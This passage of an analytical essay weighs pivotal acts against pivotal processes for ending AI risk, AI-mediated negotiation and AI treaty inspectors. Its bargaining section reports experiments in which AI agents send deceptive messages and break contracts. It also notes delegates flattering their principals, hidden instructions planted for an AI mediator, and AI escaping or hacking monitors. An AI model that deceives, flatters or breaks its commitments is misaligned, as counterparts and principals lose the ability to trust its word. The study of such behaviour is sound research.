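3. Nobody can persuade or bind them all in time, so the act has to work against unwilling rivals.
4. People can't stop these rivals without AI, or they could do it today.
5. An AI that can do what people can't is strong enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

Yudkowsky expects that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. A commenter under Critch's earlier post on the subject asked why the leader couldn't use that time to protect everyone, for instance by supplying vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, or helping rivals to compromise. But safety work takes time and money, the commenter added, so a less cautious developer might overtake the leader. Defence would also have to be feasible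 against whatever the rival systems could do.

Critch disputes the premise about unwilling rivals. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets it, but he denies that the first developer should shut down the others by force. He argues that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

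John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, despite frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation. This research gives pathogens new and sometimes more dangerous properties. He argued that banning it should be easier than stopping dangerous AI work, because everyone understands plagues and no giant industry depends on the research. Another commenter thought governments might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them than to a virus that mainly threatens individuals. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping dangerous AI work and that he should lose some credit for his prediction.

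Evidence from 2026 further supports Critch's view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers a petition by AI company staff. In connection with the petition, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive. American laboratories and policymakers still fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Many of the rivals thus look more like players in the restraint game, who would hold back if they could count on the others, than like committed opponents. But Yudkowsky's premise holds if even one capable developer refuses to hold back.

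Even if people can't do the job without AI, the AI may not need to be cleverer than a good engineer. Some tasks may be beyond people only because they take a million hours of skilled work by next month, and many copies of such an AI could supply those hours. A million copies working together would still be powerful, so this doesn't resolve the dilemma, but people could at least follow what each copy was doing. Yudkowsky's claim that useful skills carry over to harmful uses is stronger, since nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

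If he is right, success depends on alignment. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an insider who says there is no plan yet to solve superintelligence.

### What happens the day after?

The act would also have consequences for the people who ordered it. A commenter on Critch's first post asked what a team would do after destroying the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a more hostile world than before. To prevent that, the team's AI would need to be able to defeat every army, and the team would probably have to govern those countries or control their governments.

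Others in the discussion agreed that destroying the chips once would not be pivotal unless something prevented their replacement. They suggested lasting technical obstacles or mass persuasion by AI. The commenter answered that people would find ways around the obstacles, and that persuasion on that scale was a way of taking over the government. Copying researchers avoids most of these problems, but an AI that understood neuroscience well enough to do it would have to be quite general.

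The effects of a pivotal act that takes a week may have to last for decades, which is a serious difficulty for the whole idea. If they need constant enforcement, the AI that was supposed to do one job and stop becomes something close to a Nanny. The act stays limited only if its effects last without further force, or if other people accept them.

### The effects of intending it

Critch also thinks that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals would do harm long before it could do so. It must recruit people who tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the team grows they will start to suspect one another. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. The chief executive would also have reason to worry that staff willing to violate other companies' boundaries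 might walk out with a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good.

Rival laboratories would hear of the plan, at least from staff who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would race harder to avoid coming second. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to do it.

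Several commenters were unconvinced. One thought developers already had so many reasons to race that one more would make little difference. Wentworth argued that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. He gave no calculation, and the estimate seems to leave out what happens after the act.

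Another commenter proposed that a laboratory shouldn't set out to perform a pivotal act, but that good people who found themselves able to perform one should do it. The commenter thought they would only have to weigh the risk that their AI was misaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect a systematic bias. There is a bias toward acting, even if every laboratory judges honestly, because the most overconfident one decides for everyone. Suppose five laboratories each have an AI capable of a pivotal act, none of the five systems is safe, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is. If they err independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and requiring several laboratories to agree before any of them acts would greatly reduce it.

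### Could many institutions do it together?

In his second post, Critch keeps the goal of a decisive change but replaces the single actor with a pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same outcome through many actions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions.

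Critch thinks the process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody involved looks like a would-be conqueror. He admits it requires solving a great many coordination problems, and doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentler only because Critch had left it vague. He argued that somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence would follow if a country refused to be monitored and who would control those who inflicted it. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. A commenter under Critch's post wondered whether any practical way to achieve a pivotal outcome avoids politically unthinkable measures.

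Another commenter asked what the network would do if it was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, and how often it would fire on the wrong equipment. Software that could recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for a superhuman AI to hack.

Yudkowsky is right that distributing the work doesn't remove the coercion, but it does change who faces it. If forty states have agreed to the rules and inspect their own data centres, force is needed only against states that refuse, and each member can object if the system goes beyond its purpose. A single laboratory acting in secret has to coerce everyone. Critch's example doesn't show how to get forty states to agree, though, or what to do about a nuclear-armed state that refuses.

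### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, who helped found the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, would prefer to drop the term "pivotal act". Replying to Raemon, he argued that it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which are mostly not what makes complex systems safe. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by bursting into the control room and shutting the reactor down, but engineers make nuclear plants safe mostly by intervening at many points, adding layers of defence and preventing one failure from causing the next. He thinks looking for a decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one.

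In the card deck example, eighty cards that each raise the share of red aces by one percentage point would take it from 10% to 90%. The pivotal card makes the same change by itself, but none of the eighty would count as pivotal. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit contrasts pivotal acts with "steering forces". These could include profit, professional culture or the practical usefulness of alignment tools, which may push many developers in a safer direction at once.

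Bensinger answered that AGI will destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process will lead to a good future without some deliberate major action. He also argued that a general rule that heroism seldom works doesn't help people recognize the exceptions. Kulveit called this a caricature, since he had said only that most safety comes from other kinds of intervention.

Raemon more usefully asks that a plan show how the world leaves the acute risk period. Many plans that sound helpful don't achieve that, even together. Eighty small improvements are enough only if people find all eighty, the improvements don't cancel each other out, and there is time to make them before an ace turns up. Kulveit himself warns that continuity does not imply safety.

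### How much power does the task need?

Much of the disagreement is about which of two thresholds is lower. Let *u* be the lowest level of capability at which an AI could help to end the acute risk period, and *d* the lowest level at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. A weak pivotal act is possible only if *u* is below *d*. Yudkowsky believes that *u* is higher. Even if progress is gradual, developers could reach *d* first.

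But *u* also depends on people, and it falls with each government or company that agrees to restraint. A commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off in which a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. If every major government wanted to stop dangerous AI development, inspectors could close the most advanced chip factories with little or no help from AI. If all of them opposed stopping it, the AI would have to be able to overpower their armies. Yudkowsky expects so little cooperation in the time available that only a very powerful system could succeed. Critch thinks there could be enough cooperation to make a shared effort the better choice.

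## Can AI help rivals reach an agreement?

Rivals would have to agree to Critch's shared effort, and AI might help them bargain. Suppose two states are negotiating over a limit on missiles and the rights of inspectors, and each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. State A puts 80 on missiles and 20 on inspections, and state B does the reverse. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 points. If A gets its way on missiles and B gets its way on inspections, each gets 80.

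People can find that trade without help. But a treaty with 30 issues and three ways to settle each one has about 200 trillion possible outcomes. Negotiators also usually hide which issues they care about most.

### Delegates and a mediator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which the research organisation published in 2026, describes two kinds of AI for this work. A delegate represents one party. A mediator hears all the parties and proposes agreements without representing any of them. A negotiation would go roughly like this:

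1. Each delegate reads the background documents and questions its principal about anything important that they leave unclear.
2. It builds a model of what the principal wants and chooses a bargaining strategy.
3. The delegates talk to the mediator, and can tell it things they would not tell each other.
4. The mediator searches for deals that all the parties would think well of, and proposes them to the delegates.
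5. If a proposal raises an important question that a delegate can't answer with confidence, the delegate goes back to its principal.
6. The delegate returns with a proposal and an account of what it would take to get more. The principal accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes.

A trusted third party would run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system whose code everyone can read. A simpler tool without delegates would interview 3 to 300 people privately, map where they agree and disagree, and redraft a proposal until it had broad support.

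Forethought thinks people can already experiment with low-stakes AI negotiation, and suggests starting with something like agreeing on an office's temperature. High-stakes negotiation needs security that doesn't exist yet. It also needs AI delegates that serve their principals' real interests instead of pleasing them in the short run, and nobody has solved that problem. A delegate that flatters a foreign minister might bring back a treaty that sounds like a triumph but then fails in parliament. Users might also lie to an AI mediator or hide instructions to it in their documents.

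Even the opening interview is difficult. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. A state that ranks "no inspectors at this base" first may be hiding a weapon, protecting an unrelated secret or avoiding humiliation at home. A mediator could offer a different solution in each case, but only if it knew the reason.

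### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports the best-known test of an AI mediator, a system called the Habermas Machine. The test involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

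Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select the leading drafts. Members ranked these drafts themselves and privately criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

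To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

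The machine also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among people who only read one another's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit stayed the same.

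The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

These are good results for a discussion, but negotiating a treaty is much harder. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and had little reason to lie about their opinions. The machine couldn't check facts, and the researchers had screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments.

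A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains why the machine works with rankings. A system that compared how strongly people felt would be easier to exploit, because participants could exaggerate. States bargaining over weapons would have far more to gain from exaggerating than people discussing the voting age.

Others doubt that a mediator should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The study didn't examine any actual system's output.

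### From discussions to disputes

More recent work tests AI mediators in angry disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a quarrel over a basketball jersey that a buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a hostile review of the other, and either could demand an apology. An AI always played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 novice human mediators, and some had no mediator.

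The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did, and suggested more trade-offs. They also seemed to help people reach more valuable deals when the two sides' priorities left room for them, but this effect was only marginally significant. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's stated priorities from the start, which makes sense in a study of emotion but removes one of the hardest parts of a real negotiation.

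AI delegates may not sound much like the people they represent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where delegates deliberate for absent users. By the time of the report, 159 delegates had taken part in 140 deliberations. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Delegates with longer profiles of their users were no more distinctive.

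The size of the gap is uncertain because the interviews yielded only 33 opinions. But if AI delegates reflect the tendencies of their underlying model, two governments whose delegates run on similar models could appear to agree more than they do.

At least one government negotiator already uses AI to help his own side rather than to mediate. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, said he uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine, according to *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. One useful question, he said, is how to make the agreement better reflect Russia's position. If both sides do this, they may argue their cases better without getting closer to a deal.

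### What a cleverer mediator cannot fix

Suppose a state, S, owns a stock of enriched uranium, and another state, B, would pay S to give it up. Keeping the stock is worth *s* to S, and removing it is worth *b* to B. Each state knows only its own value, and any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A deal can benefit both states whenever *b* is greater than *s*, which happens half the time.

If they made every such deal, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a deal as zero. The gain from a deal is the gap *g* = *b* − *s*. A positive gap of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, so the average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

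Suppose a mediator asks both states for their values and, whenever B's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the removal is worth 0.9 to B and both states answer honestly, B gains 0.2025 on average. If B reports 0.6 instead while S stays honest, B loses some deals but pays less in the rest, and its average gain rises to 0.27. S has a similar reason to exaggerate the value of its uranium. When both states misreport, they miss some deals that would have helped them.

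The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can avoid this loss if the parties take part voluntarily, pursue their own interests and receive no outside subsidy. In this example, under the best workable procedure, the states make a deal only when the gap is at least 1/4. Integrating *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1 gives an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The states miss the 44% of worthwhile deals that have the smallest gains.

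A superintelligent mediator would face the same limit if it had to rely on what the parties chose to report. Forethought accepts this and hopes for a system in which misreporting rarely helps much, or in which the parties can't easily tell when it would.

If the mediator could verify both values, it could set the halfway price whenever *b* was greater than *s*, and the states would get the full 1/6. Some of the relevant information is on record, such as how much fuel a country's reactors need, but no archive shows how much risk a leader would accept before going to war. When a state could prove a claim that would help it, its refusal to do so is also informative. But a state might refuse because the same files contain military secrets, so verification works much better if inspectors can confirm one fact without exposing the others.

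The theorem doesn't apply when both sides already know that some deal is better than none. If *b* were always above 0.6 and *s* always below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 would suit both states and neither would need to report anything. In the restraint game, both states likewise know that mutual restraint is better than a race. Their main difficulty is that either could break the agreement.

### Agents that bargain and break promises

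Three experiments from 2026 show how AI agents behave when they bargain for themselves or for a client. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a board game resembling *Risk*, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, and only one player can win. Players can negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding. Forty people from the researchers' university played a total of 82 games, each with one person against three AI opponents. The researchers also ran AI-only games from the same starting positions.

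The human players won 41.5% of their games. The AI agents, drawn from six models, won 22.0% on average from the same positions, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. The agents' private reasoning showed that they sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of their negotiations, and Gemini did so in 31.2%. The agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and the humans kept 65.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

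The researchers then changed the agents' instructions and tested them on a larger set of positions. Agents told to deceive when necessary sent deceptive messages in 83.0% of negotiations, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling agents to bargain harder raised the win rate to 30.9%, and without negotiation it fell to 12.3%. A government that wanted to win would therefore have a reason to send a delegate that lies, at least when its opponents are as trusting as these agents.

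Making promises binding helps, but the wording of the contract matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each player held chips of mostly one color and often needed the other to spend chips on some of its moves. Across six models, players broke an average of 32% of their promises to do so, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

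When players could instead agree on a contract that software carried out automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, the result depended heavily on the form of the contract:

| Agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract turned into code | 79% |
| Contract left in ordinary language, with an AI judge | 46% |

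The contracts written in ordinary language were about as generous as the others. But players who had one tended to think it covered everything they needed, and turned down the further trades that would have let them reach the goal.

On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A state with a comfortable lead might therefore see little reason to sign one. The experiment also assumes a program with the power to carry out the terms, and no authority has that power over governments.

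The most demanding of the three tests, reported in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), used newer models. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts as customer and supplier. The contracts took weeks of simulated time to carry out, during which prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands generally did better than the models.

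The researchers then gave the models ready-made contracts to carry out, in 4,860 games. Against partners who kept their word unless cheated, the models broke the contract in between 16% and 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, typically withholding the final payment as a customer once it had all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. Either prohibiting unprovoked breaches or telling the models that they would deal with the same partner again lowered the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but often reduced profit considerably.

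These experiments differ greatly from bargaining between states. No player had to get a treaty through a parliament, answer to an army or deal with the memory of an earlier war, and the worst possible outcome was a low score. States might also instruct their delegates more carefully than these researchers did. The experiments better support two narrower conclusions: a high rate of agreement does little to show that the agreements are good, and an agent told only to maximise its side's payoff will often break a promise when doing so increases that payoff. War games resemble a crisis more closely and raise further questions about how such systems behave.

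### Pressing a rival toward security

The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thinks the greatest obstacle is that states don't realize what they could agree to. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives illustrative payoffs for two great powers with advanced AI. If both seek security through defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each could get 100 or −100, and neither can tell which.

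On these numbers, racing is better than mutual security only for a state at least 97.5% sure of winning. The temptation to cheat is also small. If a race is an even bet, worth zero on average, the calculation from the restraint game shows that inspectors can deter cheating with only a 5% chance of catching it in time. Both results depend on Drexler's assumption that AI will bring such abundance that conquest adds almost nothing. He admits that his figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. If victory were worth 200, the inspectors would need a 70% chance.

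Drexler argues that leaders dismiss mutual security because they think it is technically impossible, and that AI could make it possible. AI could help design defensive weapons and produce them in huge numbers. It could also help each side verify that the other's forces were suited to defence rather than attack. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies would keep their work, since they would build and run the new systems. He expects the change to come in steps.

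A rival might still refuse out of ignorance, institutional habit or distrust. Drexler proposes putting pressure on it to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. He would rather a state warn its rival of what will follow anyway, such as the danger to both countries if the arms race continues, than threaten a punishment it might not want to carry out. He takes this distinction between warnings and threats from the strategist Thomas Schelling. If the rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses, Drexler thinks this suggests hostile intent, and that more military preparation would be a natural response.

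The argument is useful because it explains how states could move towards an agreement without trusting each other first. Its technical premise is much weaker. Drexler supports it with the maxim that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but states can't know where to position them against a weapon nobody has invented yet. The pressure could also backfire, because a government that receives a warning while its rival builds more weapons may take the warning for a threat. It may also reject the offer because it distrusts analysis from the rival's AI, and the rival could then mistake this caution for hostility.

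### Help for cartels and plotters

Better bargaining also helps people whose agreements harm everyone else. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots and collusion between AI companies against the rest of society as examples. The confidentiality that lets two governments discuss military secrets through a mediator would be especially valuable to plotters, who need to find out who would join them without exposing themselves to anyone who might report them.

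Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and may be close to necessary for handling advanced AI safely, because competition will otherwise push developers to race. The rest of society could use the same tools to organize against cartels and coups. Forethought also expects someone to build the technology anyway, so careful developers who start early can influence which versions spread and how widely. Some uses carry little risk, such as open tools that help a group discuss a decision in public.

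The last point is the most persuasive, because it gives developers a way to choose between projects. If the technology is coming anyway, that is a reason to shape it, but not necessarily to speed it up. Forethought also expects businesses to adopt these tools sooner than diplomats, and wealthy users to benefit first. A cartel might then have a good AI negotiator years before a disarmament conference does. Forethought leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and supports only carefully chosen projects rather than faster progress on every kind of coordination tool.

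## Can AI check compliance without exposing secrets?

Arms inspectors often most need to see what a state most wants to hide. A warhead, a drug company's production records and the code of a leading AI model can all be evidence that a state is complying with a treaty, but all are worth stealing. If the state lets inspectors examine them, a rival may learn how to copy or defeat the technology, but refusing can make the state look guilty.

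This dilemma has obstructed agreements before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes Soviet objections to on-site inspection as a stumbling block throughout the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Talks on the protocol collapsed in 2001.

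Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Secrecy only partly explains this decline, since both states had accepted inspectors under New START for years. Better inspection technology could allow some agreements that states now reject because checking them would reveal too much, but it wouldn't reverse the decline by itself.

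### An inspection, step by step

Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen. An AI inspector could examine secret information, report only whether a state has kept an agreed rule, and then lose its memory of everything else. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists arms inspectors of this kind among the most promising uses of AI for coordination.

Suppose a treaty bans growing dangerous pathogens in quantity, and state B wants to check a vaccine plant in state A. The inspection might go like this:

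1. A and B agree on a precise rule, such as "this plant has grown no more than ten litres of any listed pathogen this year". They also agree on the AI, its instructions and the answers it can give.
2. Technicians from both states install the AI at the plant on a sealed computer with no network connection.
3. A loads its production records, purchase orders and sensor readings.
4. The AI looks for signs of a breach and asks A for any documents that seem to be missing.
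5. It gives one of three verdicts: kept, broken or not enough evidence.
6. Both states receive the verdict, and the technicians wipe the computer.

Forethought sketches a similar procedure, but its AI auditor writes a report that answers the agreed questions and covers how good the auditor's access was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. Forethought treats this as a form of structured transparency, a term it takes from Drexler, which broadly means letting people learn agreed facts from sensitive data without seeing the rest.

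A report is more useful than a bare verdict, but it can also reveal more secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm. Very short answers can also reveal secrets if the inspector can keep choosing new questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility in about a million, such as the exact settings of a production process. A would therefore want the two states to fix the questions beforehand and limit how often B can ask them.

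The verdict also depends on the data A loads. A could keep a second set of books, or do the forbidden work at a plant it never declared. An AI might detect that a plant bought far more growth medium than its declared output needs, but a sealed computer can't inspect the building. Forethought suggests starting with prototypes that try to detect whether their environment is real or counterfeit. For now, people would still have to visit the plant and install sensors that A can't tamper with.

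### Trusting a model instead of a proof

Cryptographers already have a technique, called secure multi-party computation, that lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. For example, two millionaires can use it to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a locked door. Someone who claims to know the door's password enters by the left or right path, out of the inspector's sight. The inspector then calls out which path to return by. Anyone who knows the password can always comply, but without it they will be on the correct side only half the time, so their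 chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. The inspector learns nothing about the password.

Lawfare explains how the United States and China could use such techniques to check an AI treaty. Each could run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result was correct. The proof would show that the code ran on a certain file, but each country would need another way to show that the file is an accurate record of what happened.

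These methods also need an exact definition of the calculation. Nobody has one for a question like "do these records suggest a hidden weapons programme?" For such cases, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose Trusted Capable Model Environments. The idea is to let an AI model play the part of a third party whom everyone trusts. It has three conditions:

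- Statelessness. The model can't remember or learn anything from the data it sees.
- Explicit information flow control. The parties fix in advance what can enter and leave the system, and can verify that it is running the agreed model, instructions and limits.
- A trustworthy and capable model. It can do the task well enough for the parties, and behaves as they expect.

One example is a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores personal data safely. An AI model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

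| Method | What it suits | What the parties must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | An exact calculation on several parties' data | Mathematical assumptions, or some parties not colluding |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact claim that one party makes to others | The mathematical soundness of the proof |
| Trusted Capable Model Environment | A loosely defined question about messy data | The model's judgement and the sealed environment |

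The new method gives up mathematical guarantees of correctness and secrecy. Users of a cryptographic system can often show that breaking it would require solving a problem mathematicians believe is intractable, but users of an AI inspector have only evidence that the model usually judges well and that the computer doesn't leak secrets. Shumailov and colleagues think this loss is partly unavoidable, because nobody can translate a loosely worded question exactly into mathematics.

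The hardware isn't ready either. Some chips have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a program and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. But Shumailov and colleagues found that the versions in Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips didn't keep data in memory confidential or guarantee its deletion. An attacker might also infer secrets from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it, which the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints, then run inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

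They also gave a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed colouring gave any two connected points the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings, so an inspector with that record would wrongly accuse most of those who had complied. Newer models have long overtaken this one, so its score is weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The more lasting result is that the model succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colouring. An AI inspector should probably leave exact calculations to ordinary software, which both states can read line by line, and use its own judgement only where no such software exists.

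### What researchers have built for warheads

Nuclear warheads are an extreme case of this dilemma, because inspectors must become confident that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) call this a paradox in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, and propose a solution that resembles a photographic negative. A neutron source makes the uranium or plutonium in a warhead emit more neutrons, which leave bubbles in an array of detectors.

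Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles to a detector that can hold 1,000. The warhead's owner secretly preloads that detector with 700 bubbles and uses the same calculation to preload every other detector. If the object on the stand matches the genuine warhead, every detector ends at 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed some of the material, the picture is not blank. The inspector never measures the secret design, so there is no need to hide it afterwards.

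*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau et al., 2025) describes a neutron imager built on the same principle, which needs no AI. In a demonstration, the imager correctly accepted matching objects and rejected others.

When inspectors compare a warhead with a template, they can't be sure that the template is genuine, and each template works only for warheads of the same design. Lyu and colleagues, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, propose replacing the template with a neural network. In their plan, the owner builds a plastic wall between the warhead and 1,024 detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the owner fills 60% of them in a secret pattern that scrambles the neutrons' paths. The network then predicts from the scrambled neutron counts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

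So far the researchers have tested the network only in computer simulations, using a simplified public warhead design and others they can't publish. The fakes included a warhead with its uranium enrichment cut from 96% to 49%, and one with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium missing. The researchers report that the network tells real from fake, but give no error rate. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) notes that the project has cleared only the first step, though its headline suggests more progress.

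The network also classifies loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if the amount and enrichment are right. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the network isn't using the secret design. But it also means the network checks only for weapons material, so a state with enough uranium to spare could hand over lumps of it for destruction and keep its finished warheads.

*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) describes a neural network that works on encrypted measurements, so the computer running it doesn't need access to the unencrypted data.

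### Where an AI inspector fits among other checks

Nuclear inspectors can measure something physical. For example, the 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that inspectors have no comparable test for whether an AI system will do harm. A 2026 analysis from Uppsala University contrasts sarin, which has no civilian use, with AI chips, which can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors therefore have to judge what an AI system can do.

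Checking compliance takes rare expertise. According to Uppsala, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service. An AI inspector would ease the shortage of qualified inspectors, since one good system could run at many sites.

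Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify rules about the large-scale use of AI chips:

- security features in the chips that record what they do
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

An AI inspector would mainly help with the first three, by testing whether the data they collect fit what a state has declared. Ordinary software could run these tests, but programmers would have to foresee every trick. Human auditors can change their approach as they go, though they may have to live in isolation afterwards so that they don't leak secrets. An AI auditor can also adapt, and its memory can be wiped afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have since become much more capable, but to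 inspect treaty compliance they must also be reliable when a government is trying to fool them.

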